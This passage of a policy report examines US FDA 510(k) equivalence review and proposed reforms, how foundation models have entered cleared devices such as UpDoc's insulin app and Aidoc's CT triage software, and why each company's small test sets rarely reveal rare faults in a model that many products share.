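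A ban on using recalled devices as predicates would catch only faults that were already known, and most of the predicate recalls that Kadakia and colleagues found came after the next device's clearance. A blanket ban could also do harm, because a company that recalls a pump and redesigns its faulty valve will often want to use the old pump as the predicate for the repaired one. Markey's version avoided this problem by considering whether the new device repeated the flaw, but reviewers would then have to establish what the flaw was, and the recall database often gives only a broad category of cause.

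The FDA took a milder approach in its 2023 draft. It recommended that a company first list all the legally valid predicates and then choose among them by four criteria:

- The predicate's maker tested it with well-established methods, such as a recognised standard.
- It has continued to perform safely, judging by reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions.
- It has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use.
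- It has had no recall related to its design.

For example, if the injury database contains many reports of battery failure in an infusion pump, the company should look for a different pump to use as its predicate. If there is no better predicate, it should explain how the new device avoids the problem. The company should also describe its choice in the public 510(k) summary, so that outsiders can see how it weighed the predicate's record.

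Covington's *Concerns for 510(k) Sponsors After FDA Proposes Major Shift* (2023), from a law firm that advises device makers, warned that the guidance would "drastically shift" how companies identify predicates. The FDA said it was not changing the legal standard, and a company could still choose a recalled predicate. Both may be right, since companies tend to follow even a voluntary recommendation if reviewers are likely to ask about it.

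The FDA has not put the advice into effect, and the document was still a draft in March 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* listed it only under "Under Construction", the heading for documents that the device centre intends to develop as resources permit. According to the same document, the centre aims to act on 80% of drafts within three years of the end of the comment period and on all of them within five. For this draft, the three years end on 6 December 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the top priorities for fiscal 2027 include guidance on AI-enabled devices, generative AI and surgical robots.

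Even if the advice were in force, a company would check only the predicates it was considering, not their ancestors. Among the surgical meshes that Zargar and Carr traced, the recalled ancestor was on average three generations back, so many of these checks would have found no recall.

### Europe's contract rule

The Institute of Medicine committee noted that other countries with large device markets do not use equivalence to a predicate as their standard for approval. But European makers could still support a device with clinical studies of a competitor's similar product, even if they had never seen its design files. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since May 2021, restricted this practice for implants and for devices in the highest-risk class.

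The maker of such a device must normally run a clinical investigation. It can rely on a competitor's device instead only if a contract gives it full and continuing access to the competitor's technical documentation. The clinical evaluation of the competitor's device must also have met the new regulation's requirements. Familiar products such as sutures, staples and dental fillings are separately exempt from the clinical investigation.

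The two devices must also match in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics, including having the same materials in contact with the same tissues. European guidance from 2020 requires a single older device to match in all three respects. A maker therefore could not justify a hip the way DePuy justified the ASR XL, by combining features from several predicates.

Continuing access matters because many faults appear only after years of use. If the first company finds that its alloy sheds particles, the second company can learn this from the file. In the United States, a company that names a rival's device as its predicate usually sees only the public summary.

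A competitor has little reason to sign, so the rule pushes makers towards relying on their own earlier devices or running new clinical studies, which produce better evidence but take time and money. In 2023 the EU, worried about shortages, gave makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply with the whole regulation.

### Judging the developer instead of the product

Software changes much more often than implants do, and reviewing every significant change can be slow. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot of software precertification, in which it would assess the company first. It chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Verily, from more than 100 applicants. The agency planned to assess how each company handled patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility and cybersecurity, and whether it looked for problems before they caused harm. A certified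 company could then have launched low-risk software without review and other software after a shorter review, while monitoring how the software performed in use.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and reported that it could not run such a programme under existing law. It could not make the volunteers supply more information than the law already required, and it had been able to try the approach on only a few products. The pilot therefore did not settle whether good processes reliably lead to good products. It also left open who would do the monitoring if a company failed. One participant, Pear Therapeutics, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023.

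Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology AI, proposed something similar for a narrower group of products. In October 2025, its consultants petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of software that detect, diagnose or triage suspected disease on medical images from 510(k) review. The law allows this exemption for a class II device if other controls give reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2025). The affected product codes made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

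A company with at least one earlier clearance of the relevant kind could have sold new products without a new 510(k) if it monitored them after sale, trained users and published information about them. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argued that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assisted with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks.

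On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a proposed 510(k) exemption for radiology AI after receiving more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that a clearance shows that one device matched one predicate, which does not establish that the company is good at developing devices or would follow the same methods next time. The agency also reasoned that finding a suspicious spot and estimating whether it is cancer need different tests, so success at one does not carry over to the other.

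The FDA had evidence that one clearance does not prove a company's competence. Under one product code for such software, every 510(k) it cleared over several years had first gone on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had authorisation for a similar device. The evidence is limited, because the FDA chose which code to cite and a hold means only that reviewers needed more from the company.

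Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if the software began making mistakes. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown when the software gives its answer. If the software marks a spot on a screening mammogram, the doctor may have to order a biopsy to find out whether it was right. The petition also left each company to decide how much monitoring its product needed and gave the FDA no way to evaluate the plan.

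RSNA, a professional society for radiologists, pointed out that one foundation model can perform many tasks with little further training, and that the exemption would have covered entirely new products as well as small changes. A company with a single clearance could have put a series of tools built on one model into hospitals without any FDA reviewer checking whether they were as good as the first.

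The FDA suggested that companies use a predetermined change control plan. The maker lists future changes and the tests it will apply to them, the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission. This avoids repeated reviews of an existing product, but a new product still needs its own review.

### The case for keeping equivalence

The main practical argument for equivalence is that it is quicker and cheaper than premarket approval. In fiscal 2026 the FDA's standard fee was $26,067 for a 510(k) and $579,272 for a premarket approval application. A 2010 survey by Makower, Meer and Denend, in which more than 200 companies reported their own costs, found that bringing a product from concept to market cost an average of about $31 million through a 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval. Part of the gap reflects differences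 between the products, since those needing premarket approval are riskier and often more complex.

The FDA cleared 3,173 devices through the equivalence pathway in 2017, or 82% of all the devices it cleared or approved that year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to modernize medical device approval process* (2018). Reviewing all of them for full approval would have required many more staff or made companies wait much longer.

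Defenders also argue that the pathway suits steady improvement. If a pump maker develops a better alarm, reviewers can concentrate on the alarm because the rest of the pump has not changed. If the company had to prove the safety of the whole pump again, it might put off the improvement. The argument is plausible, but the Institute of Medicine committee found no data that could show whether the pathway helps or hinders innovation, and it declined to treat speed to market as a measure of innovation.

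Defenders also cite the low annual recall rate. That argument fits the average device, though recalls undercount faults because companies miss some and fail to report others.

Equivalence is harder to defend for AI. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that the comparison makes sense for a catheter because its shape and material largely determine what it does. Two machine-learning models with the same design and training data can still learn different things. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers trained four identical image networks from different random starting points, and some features that one network learned had no counterpart in the others. Having the "same technological characteristics" is therefore weak evidence that two models perform equally well.

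Companies have also obtained clearance for AI devices by comparing them with software that contained no AI. Kim traces WRDensity, a 2020 program that assesses breast density on mammograms, through a chain of earlier devices that includes non-AI software and goes back to 1991, the earliest point in the FDA's records of the chain. Device categories are also broad, so software that outlines organs with deep learning can share a category, and therefore a risk class, with a tool for adjusting image brightness. The five largest categories of AI device contain nearly half of all AI devices, and none has a special control specific to AI.

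Kim goes too far in saying the pathway has no testing requirements. When a device uses different technology from its predicate, its maker must supply data, and the FDA's objections to the radiology submissions show that reviewers examine test results closely. But the criticism of the comparison holds even if the testing is good, because when a new model performs as well as its predicate on the company's test images, reviewers still don't know whether the two make the same mistakes.

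Kim's remedies range from stricter device rules to regulating medical AI as a drug or through a new FDA centre. Regulating it as a drug would bring more clinical trials, but a trial of one product would not by itself show which other products contain the same model.

### Which reforms could expose a shared fault

A reform that makes each comparison stricter can still leave a shared fault hidden if nobody can link the products that have it. The proposals differ in whether they would make that link possible, and in whether they would work for faults passed down a predicate chain or for faults in a part that several products contain.

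| Reform | Fault passed down a chain | Fault in a shared part |
|---|---|---|
| Direct proof for each device (2011) | Tests could reveal it in each device | Tests could reveal it, but would not link the products |
| Newer predicates (2018) | No, because older ancestors remain | No |
| Fixed performance criteria | Yes, if a criterion measures it | Yes, if a criterion measures it, and results would be comparable |
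| Avoiding or barring recalled predicates | Only after someone finds the fault | Rarely |
| European contract rule | The later maker can see the earlier maker's file | Only between the two companies |
| Precertification | Partly, within one company's products | Partly, within one company's products |
| Radiology exemption | No, because new products skip review | No, unless monitoring happens to find it |

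Besides making comparison stricter, fixed criteria can reveal faults that several products share. If ten companies have to run their note-summarising software on the same test set, and five of the products drop "no" from the same notes, the FDA can see a pattern that ten separate comparisons would have hidden. It would then need to know whether those five use the same model. A test set can miss the fault if its notes are too short to trigger it, and a company might tune its product to the test.

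The 2023 draft on predicates could widen the search slightly, because in it the FDA asks companies to check its notices of emerging safety problems. These notices can cover different kinds of device from different manufacturers, for example when they share a faulty material. But a company would look for notices about the predicate it wanted to use, so a maker of heart monitors would have no reason to look up a feeding pump, even if both contained the same part.

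Under precertification, the FDA would have appraised the company that sold the finished software. That is the wrong company to appraise for faults in a foundation model, which begin with the upstream developer. Appraising that developer could cover all its customers at once, but the pilot did not test this.

The 2011 committee's proposals for follow-up come closer to detecting problems in shared parts, because joined records from before and after sale could reveal the same failure in several products. The records would still need to identify each product's parts. The 2023 law on cyber devices does require companies to list software components, but it came out of concern about hackers, not from these reforms.

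The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that FDA-style review works best on finished applications, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might cause. It adds that reviewers of those applications would need documentation of the underlying model, including its training data. Among the reforms governments have adopted, Europe's contract rule comes closest to this, because it gives a maker continuing access to another company's file. But the rule applies to the company whose device the maker claims to match, not to the maker's parts suppliers.

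## Foundation models inside devices already cleared

Manufacturers have already put foundation models into devices that the FDA has cleared. For each clearance, the agency publishes a short file, usually its letter and a summary by the manufacturer, and sometimes a summary by its reviewers. An outsider trying to find every device built on a faulty model would have to start with these files, but manufacturers seldom identify the model in them and sometimes don't mention using one.

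### An insulin app that patients can talk to

The FDA (2025) cleared an app from UpDoc, a small Californian company, on 23 December 2025. When UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance in June 2026, it called the app the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". Large language models are the foundation models behind chatbots.

The app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. A doctor sets the treatment plan in a web portal, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for changing the dose. Patients report their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin they took, by typing, chatting or speaking, and the app tells them what to take next. The software on the company's servers consists of a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service, which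 presumably works out the dose.

UpDoc's predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which also calculates the next insulin dose for people with type 2 diabetes. UpDoc noted in its summary that d-Nav had never had a design-related recall, as the FDA's 2023 draft guidance on choosing predicates recommends. The FDA classifies both products as drug-dose calculators, under a regulation for devices that predict normal lung function. This classification doesn't harm patients, but someone looking for conversational AI is unlikely to search there.

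In its summary, UpDoc listed voice and chat entry as a key difference from d-Nav, whose patients use a keypad. The table of differences in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* omits this and lists only the insulins each product supports. The FDA reviewers wrote "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies" and named no language model. They relied on usability studies, in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks, and on software documents covering the design, risks and test results.

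There is a good case for clearing the app on this evidence. Fixed rules compute the dose, so the same data and plan always give the same dose. The app changes a dose by no more than 20% at a time unless the doctor sets another limit. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes the design as keeping the AI "on a short leash". Reviewers can check rules like these against worked cases, and a trial in patients would add little to their confidence in the arithmetic.

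But the rules work only on what the Conversation Service passes to them. Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 60, below a target range of 80 to 130. The patient stumbles over the number, and the software records 160. The rules now call for more insulin when the patient needs less. If the current dose is 30 units, the 20% limit would allow an increase to 36, when the right dose might have been 24. UpDoc's plan for future changes refers to averaging several readings, so a single mistake would usually do less damage. Averaging would not help if the model misinterpreted the same accent or phrase every time.

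Symptoms are harder still, because the software may have to interpret what the patient says. UpDoc states that the app doesn't interpret symptoms and only lets patients log whether they have them, which is true when a patient ticks a box. But if a patient says "I've been a bit wobbly since lunch", the software has to decide whether this is a sign of low blood sugar, some other symptom that should lock the app, or small talk. If it fails to recognise a symptom, the lock won't protect the patient.

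UpDoc may well have tested all this, and FDA reviewers may have seen the results, since the reviewers refer to testing across the situations the company anticipated. The public file gives no error rate for spoken entries. It also doesn't show who made the language model, which version UpDoc uses or whose servers it runs on. If another company found that the same model drops "no" from what people say, nobody could tell from the file that UpDoc's patients might be affected.

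### Why the government counts no generative AI device

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none yet enabled by generative AI. In the same article, UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, welcomed the FDA's discussion paper on the subject.

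UpDoc's product uses generative AI in the ordinary sense of the term, because its language model produces text when it talks with patients. The most likely explanation is that HHS counts a device as generative only if the generative model performs the medical function. In UpDoc's product, that function is calculating a dose, and fixed rules do the calculation. If HHS counts this way, many cleared devices could use language models to talk to patients without being included in its total.

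The way the FDA compiles its AI list could also be responsible. According to Alshahrani, the agency finds devices mainly by searching decision summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list is not exhaustive. The FDA's summary for UpDoc uses none of the obvious terms, so a search might miss it.

UpDoc's announcement may also have covered more than the FDA reviewed. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, refers to "what the company describes as" the first such device. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, points out in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the public record describes a limited insulin-management product, not a general-purpose AI doctor. The record doesn't show whether the version cleared in December already used the language model that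 the company advertised in June.

Generative AI can reach patients without clearance. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives wellness recommendations, and the company said this needed no submission to the FDA. The FDA has also admitted generative products to a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. Aidoc and a few others have a "breakthrough" designation for generative tools that draft radiology reports or analyse pathology images, but the designation does not allow them to sell the tools.

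### Aidoc's scan-reading software

A device can be built on a foundation model without being generative. Aidoc, an Israeli company, sells BriefCase-Triage, which searches CT scans for urgent conditions and alerts radiologists to suspected cases so they can read them sooner. It produces a flag and a preview image but does not generate new text or pictures.

On 7 January 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a version that looks for 11 conditions in the chest, abdomen and pelvis, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture. In February the FDA (2026) cleared a second version for four more conditions, including a collapsed lung and fluid around the heart. In both files, Aidoc described the product as a "foundation model-based artificial intelligence (AI) system". The company calls the range CARE, for Clinical AI Reasoning Engine.

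The predicate for both versions is Aidoc's own tool for detecting aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), which the FDA cleared in May 2025. Aidoc states in the 2026 summaries that it had fine-tuned this predicate, too, from a locked foundation model. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a particular task, and a locked model does not change while in use.

Aidoc had not mentioned this when the FDA cleared the predicate. In the summary for that clearance, the company referred to "deep learning", the general term for training large neural networks, and to an "artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images". It described the device as mostly identical to its previous version, with changes to the algorithm's training and to the results.

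Aidoc used nearly the same words for a rib-fracture tool that the FDA cleared in December 2024. According to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), Aidoc later announced that this was the first clearance based on its CARE foundation model.

The foundation model therefore entered the public record as a change in the training process. By January 2026, the new device and its predicate had both been fine-tuned from a foundation model, so the model counted as a similarity. A comparison of the two devices would not reveal a fault that both had inherited.

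Reviewers had data on how well the finished devices worked. Aidoc tested the January version on 280 scans for each of the 11 conditions, from six US sites, against the readings of three senior radiologists. It caught between 94% of cases (for kidney stones that block the urinary tract) and 99.3% (for spleen injuries), and it correctly identified at least 95.7% of the scans without each condition. The aortic tool had caught 92.7% of cases in its own study. These results measure accuracy on those scans equally well whether or not Aidoc calls the algorithm a foundation model, and the full submissions may have given reviewers much more information about the algorithm. The use of that term matters most to someone outside the agency who is trying to link devices.

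Innolitics thinks companies deliberately choose familiar terms to make a new device look more like its predicate and to tell competitors less. It knows the industry, but it gives no evidence of Aidoc's motives, and habit could also explain the wording. The conclusion of the summary for the aortic tool mentions "incidental pulmonary embolism", a blood clot in the lung, which the tool does not look for. The same phrase appears in the summary for the 11 conditions, so Aidoc evidently reused old text.

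The FDA's letter for the February clearance has the number K253578, but the pages of Aidoc's summary have K253878, so anyone who copied the number from the summary would search for the wrong file.

#### When one company makes the model and the product

Aidoc developed both the CARE model and the devices based on it. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported in September that the FDA had cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which the company also built on its own foundation model.

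This makes a shared fault much easier to trace. If Aidoc finds that its model overlooks injuries in very thin patients, it knows which of its products to check, and the FDA can deal with one company that is legally responsible for all of them instead of writing to a hundred manufacturers, as it did over contaminated heparin.

Correcting a fault in the underlying model would not correct the devices until Aidoc rebuilt and tested each one, because each contains an algorithm that Aidoc fine-tuned and then locked. The devices are more like the pumps that contained IPnet than like products that send requests to a hosted model.

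The single-company arrangement may not last. According to Innolitics, HOPPR offers its foundation model to other medical device companies to build their own tools on. Those tools would share a component but have different manufacturers, and perhaps different predicates.

### How many devices use a foundation model

By May 2026 Innolitics had identified 14 authorised devices that it thought were built on foundation models or similar designs. It sorted them by the strength of the evidence:

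- For two devices, the manufacturer used the term "foundation model" in the FDA summary. These are the two Aidoc clearances of early 2026.
- For four, the summary refers to a technique common in foundation models, either a transformer (the network design behind most language models) or self-supervised learning (training on data that nobody has labelled).
- For eight, Innolitics inferred the connection from press releases, research papers or the range of things the device can do.

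The FDA's files support the first group and add a device missing from Innolitics's list, the aortic tool of May 2025. Aidoc confirmed in the later summaries that it had fine-tuned this tool from a foundation model. Manufacturers have now acknowledged in FDA files that three devices were built on foundation models.

The second group is less certain because companies also use these techniques for single-purpose products. Apple, for example, used self-supervised learning on data from more than 86,000 people to develop a feature that notifies users of possible high blood pressure. Innolitics doesn't show that Apple adapted that model for anything else.

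The third group is mixed. Aidoc's rib-fracture tool belongs in the count if the company's announcement is accurate. Paige Prostate, which helps pathologists find cancer, almost certainly does not belong. The FDA authorised it in 2021, and Innolitics itself explains that its design is older than Virchow, the foundation model its maker later developed. Researchers also tested Virchow against Paige Prostate. The evidence for a 2021 mammography tool from Lunit is also weak, because it comes from the company's later research and marketing.

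Fourteen is therefore too high a count of confirmed cases, but it could be lower than the real number, because a manufacturer can describe a foundation model simply as deep learning. Counting the rib-fracture tool, DeepHealth's software and UpDoc, the makers of at least six cleared devices acknowledge using a foundation model, in an FDA file or in public. According to Innolitics, the FDA plans to tag devices that contain foundation models, which would make the count more reliable if manufacturers have to supply the information.

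### The wider population of AI devices

These few devices belong to a fast-growing group. Alshahrani counted 18 authorisations of AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025, with another 181 in the first half of 2026. The FDA's list has 1,614 authorisations but only about 1,195 different devices, because each new version has its own entry. Radiology accounts for 76% of the authorisations, and about a quarter of all entries are for scanners and other imaging machines with AI functions.

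In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics counted 81 authorisations in the first quarter and 86 in the second. The total of 167 is 14 fewer than Alshahrani found for the same six months. Both counts depend on someone deciding which devices contain AI. Both found that most authorisations were by equivalence, which accounted for 84 of the 86 in Innolitics' second-quarter count and 96% of Alshahrani's full list.

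#### What the new devices are compared with

Many AI devices have predicates that contain no AI. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 came through 510(k), and the researchers could identify a main predicate for 155. Some devices shared a predicate, so there were 141 different predicates, of which 91 (64.5%) were on the FDA's AI list and 50 (35.5%) were not.

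The second figure may be slightly too high, because the FDA's list leaves out some AI devices and the researchers would have counted those as having no AI. But it covers only immediate predicates, and an AI predicate may itself have had a predicate without AI, as Kim found when tracing a breast-density program.

The predicates were also young, with a median age of 2.2 years, compared with an average of 4.5 years for the surgical meshes. Only 14 of the 141 were used to clear more than one device in 2024, so a fault in a typical predicate would have passed directly to just one of that year's devices. A single year is too short, though, to show how many descendants a predicate will have. Aidoc's aortic tool had two within nine months of its own clearance.

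Changing the algorithm rarely seems to hinder clearance. Innolitics, a consultancy, studied 1,457 AI records for *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (2026) and found at least 85 devices whose predicates examined a different part of the body. At least one in five had a predicate with a different product code. Aidoc used a single clearance for head scans as the predicate for tools that detect neck fractures, free gas in the abdomen and rib fractures. Innolitics advises that replacing hand-written rules with deep learning is no obstacle. In its 100-point score for the distance between a device and its predicate, the type of algorithm counts for 5 points, while a different type of imaging can count for 15.

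The Innolitics study includes only cleared devices. It could not count the companies that tried a distant predicate and withdrew, or that the FDA turned down, so it shows which comparisons have worked but not how often. Still, it is consistent with the Aidoc files, where a device built on a new kind of model joined the chain of predicates without being treated as a new kind of device.

#### Evidence from patients

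Few of these devices have evidence on whether they improve patients' health. Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and medical journals for studies of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward from the start, and 12 had posted results. Three (0.2%) had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

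The search would miss a trial that was not registered or whose record did not name the device. Some devices should not need such a trial, since nobody expects software that removes noise from an image to change death rates by itself. But the argument for triage software is that faster reading helps patients, which a trial could test. For most AI devices, the remaining evidence is like Aidoc's, which measures how accurately the software reads stored scans. UpDoc's public file lacks even accuracy figures.

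### Changing a device after clearance

A company may want to update its software many times after clearance, and it must normally file a new 510(k) for any major change in intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company first decides for itself whether a change requires filing, using FDA guidance, and records its reasons. If it wrongly decides not to file, the device is legally adulterated and misbranded.

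With a predetermined change control plan, the company and the FDA settle some of these questions in advance. Under the plan that the FDA cleared along with the app, UpDoc handles each change in three steps:

1. It checks that the change falls into one of the plan's categories and leaves the intended use as it was.
2. It tests the new software. The app has to pass every automated test, including tests of functions that were not supposed to change. Clinical and technical specialists review the change, and UpDoc tests it with users if the risk calls for that.
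3. If the change passes, UpDoc releases it without a new 510(k), tells patients and doctors about it, and keeps a record.

Such plans are still uncommon. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and Innolitics found references to them in 12 of the 86 from the second quarter of 2026 (14%).

FDA reviewers wrote that UpDoc's plan has six categories of change, but they listed only five. UpDoc's own summary also has five, which match the reviewers' list, so "six" is probably a slip. Readers of the public file cannot be certain that no category is missing. None of the five mentions the language model, though some touch on it:

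| Category of change | Example from the plan | Connection with the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | Redefining the symptoms of low blood sugar | Changes which symptoms count, not how the software recognises them in speech |
| Insulin products | Adding a newly approved insulin | None |
| Dosing features | Adjusting mealtime doses for carbohydrates | Indirect, if patients report their meals by voice |
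| Appearance and ease of use | Adding Spanish or Mandarin | Strong, if patients can converse in the new language |
| Ways of entering data | Enabling voice commands | Strong, because a model may have to turn speech into data |

The fifth category covers added channels for entering data, such as a connection to a new glucose monitor. Replacing UpDoc's language model with a newer one would change the software behind an existing channel, though UpDoc could argue that the new model is a new way of entering the same data. The plan requires imported data to match manually entered values exactly. That test suits a glucose monitor, whose readings are already numbers. With speech, testers first have to decide what a patient who rambled or corrected themselves would have typed.

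Adding Mandarin to the app raises a similar problem. Translating the buttons changes only the appearance, but a spoken conversation depends on how well the model works in Mandarin. UpDoc limits this category to changes that don't affect safety-critical tasks, and reporting a glucose reading is surely one of those.

The plan's strongest safeguard, which requires every change to preserve the fixed rules that calculate the dose, does not help here. A new language model would leave those rules untouched but could still record 160 when the patient said 60.

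A replacement model seems to fit none of the five categories, so UpDoc would have to apply the ordinary test of whether the change could significantly affect safety. It could argue that the change is not significant because the dosing rules are the same and the new model did well in testing, or that it is significant because misunderstanding a patient could lead to a wrong dose. If it decided that the change was not significant, it would record this in its own files, which FDA inspectors can read but the public cannot.

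An upstream developer might also update the model without any decision by UpDoc. The public file does not show whether UpDoc runs the model itself, so it leaves open whether this could happen.

Unlike UpDoc's letter, the FDA's letter for Aidoc's 11-condition device has no paragraph clearing a change control plan, and *K252970 BriefCase-Triage*, an unofficial copy of the agency's database record, lists none either. Aidoc therefore has to apply the ordinary test whenever it retrains the algorithm. It filed new 510(k)s for the rib-fracture and aortic tools when it changed how it trained them, with new studies of 308 and 509 scans. In both cases it had also changed the range of scans the tool could read, so the new training may not have been the only reason to file.

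A company could write a plan that covers a new model. Innolitics offers to help clients use such plans to avoid needing a new clearance every time they fine-tune a foundation model. UpDoc's plan might include a large set of recorded conversations, the correct entry for each, and a limit on a new model's errors. It would protect only UpDoc's patients. If a new version failed the test, UpDoc could keep using the old one for as long as it was available, but the plan would not require it to warn other companies that use the same model.

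## What testing each product can and cannot find

UpDoc's automated tests and Aidoc's sets of stored scans each check one company's product. Such tests can measure a product's usual accuracy, but they are much worse at finding a rare fault in a model that many products share, mostly because one company's tests may include too few cases for the fault to appear.

The tests are usually small. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the FDA's public files on 691 AI devices. Only 323 files gave the size of the test sample. Among those, the median was 300, and the middle half ranged from 135 to 700.

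### A fault that appears once in 5,000 uses

Suppose a model drops the word "no" from one medical note in 5,000, and a company tests its note-summarising product on 300 notes. If *p* is the chance of a failure in any one case and *n* is the number of cases, the chance that the test shows at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault has probability p of appearing in any one case, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent cases is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 5,000, a company that tests 300 cases has about a 6% chance of seeing the fault, and one that tests 700 has about a 13% chance. A 95% chance would require about 15,000 cases.

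Even if a company sees no failures in 300 cases, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, which is 50 times the true rate in this example.

Now suppose 100 companies build products on the same model, and each tests its own product on 300 notes.

| | One product, 300 cases | All 100 products, 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.06 | 6 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 5.8% | 99.8% |
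| Chance of two or more failures | 0.2% | 98% |

About six of the 100 companies would see one failure each, and probably none would see two. A single failure gives a company little evidence. If it runs the same note again, the model may get it right, because language models often give different answers to the same input. The company could reasonably record a one-off error and not investigate further, without knowing that about five others had done the same.

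Patients would encounter the fault much more often than testers would. If each product handled 1,000 notes a day, the fault would occur about 20 times a day across all the products, but only once every five days in any one of them.

The formula assumes that every case has the same chance of failing, that the cases are independent, and that testers recognise every failure. Pooling also assumes that all 100 products run the same version of the model and that the companies' adaptations have not changed the failure rate.

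Recognising failures from the shared fault may be the hardest part, because products also make ordinary mistakes. If each product gets 5% of its notes wrong for unrelated reasons, the 30,000 pooled cases contain about 1,500 ordinary mistakes and six from the shared fault. Nobody would notice the overall error rate rising from 5% to 5.02%. The companies would have to pool the actual mistakes, and someone would have to see that six of them look alike.

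### When every test leaves out the trigger

Testing more cases does not help if none of them can trigger the fault. Suppose the model drops "no" only from notes longer than ten pages, and only in 1 of every 100 such notes. If 2% of hospital notes are that long, the overall rate is 1 in 5,000, as before. But if all 100 companies test only on short notes, *p* is zero in their tests, and they cannot find the fault whether they pool 30,000 cases or 30 million.

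If the companies test only a tenth as many long notes as hospitals have, the pooled tests have a 45% chance of showing the fault.

A company that tests 300 long notes has a 95% chance of finding the fault without anyone else's data. It would need to test 15,000 notes chosen at random to have the same chance. But to know to test long notes, the company has to suspect that length matters, and it might not unless it has heard about the fault from someone else.

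Companies in the same field may also leave out the same cases, for example because they get their data from similar hospitals. Outsiders can seldom check whether this has happened. Of the 691 files Lin and colleagues examined, only 127 gave the number of test sites (the median was four), and only 31 described the patients' demographics.

### One failure at a time or a hundred at once

Sharing a model also changes how failures are spread over time. If 100 products each have a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year, one product fails per year on average, whether or not they share a model.

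If 100 products each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the average is one failure a year. If they fail independently, most years have zero, one or two failures, and the standard deviation is about 1. If they always fail together, about one year in 100 has 100 failures and the rest have none. The average is still one, but the standard deviation is about 10.

Most real cases lie between fully independent failures and failures that always occur together. If each of *m* products has a chance *q* of failing, and the failures of any two have a correlation *r*, the standard deviation of the number that fail is the square root of m × q × (1 − q) × (1 + (m − 1) × r). For 100 products that each have a 1% chance of failing, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 1 to 3.3.

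A hospital can usually replace one failed product with a rival's, but not if the rivals have failed too. A record without failures is also less reassuring when products share a model. With independent products, at least one fails in 63% of years, so regulators regularly learn something about how the products fail. If the products only fail together, regulators will probably see no failures for decades.

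Sharing a model can still be worth the risk. If the shared model halved each product's chance of failing, patients would suffer half as many failures on average. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against assuming that relying on one algorithm is bad because planting a single crop is. In decisions such as hiring and lending, they doubt that a common algorithm makes it more likely that every employer or lender rejects the same person. Their warning applies to medicine too, although a hospital has more reason than an employer to worry about every tool failing at once.

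### Different models with the same mistakes

The calculations so far have treated products on the same model as linked and products on different models as independent, but several studies suggest that different models also make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. For another 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

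*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for estimates of quantities. Researchers gave 15 small models 529 questions that called for a rough number. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from different models contained about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

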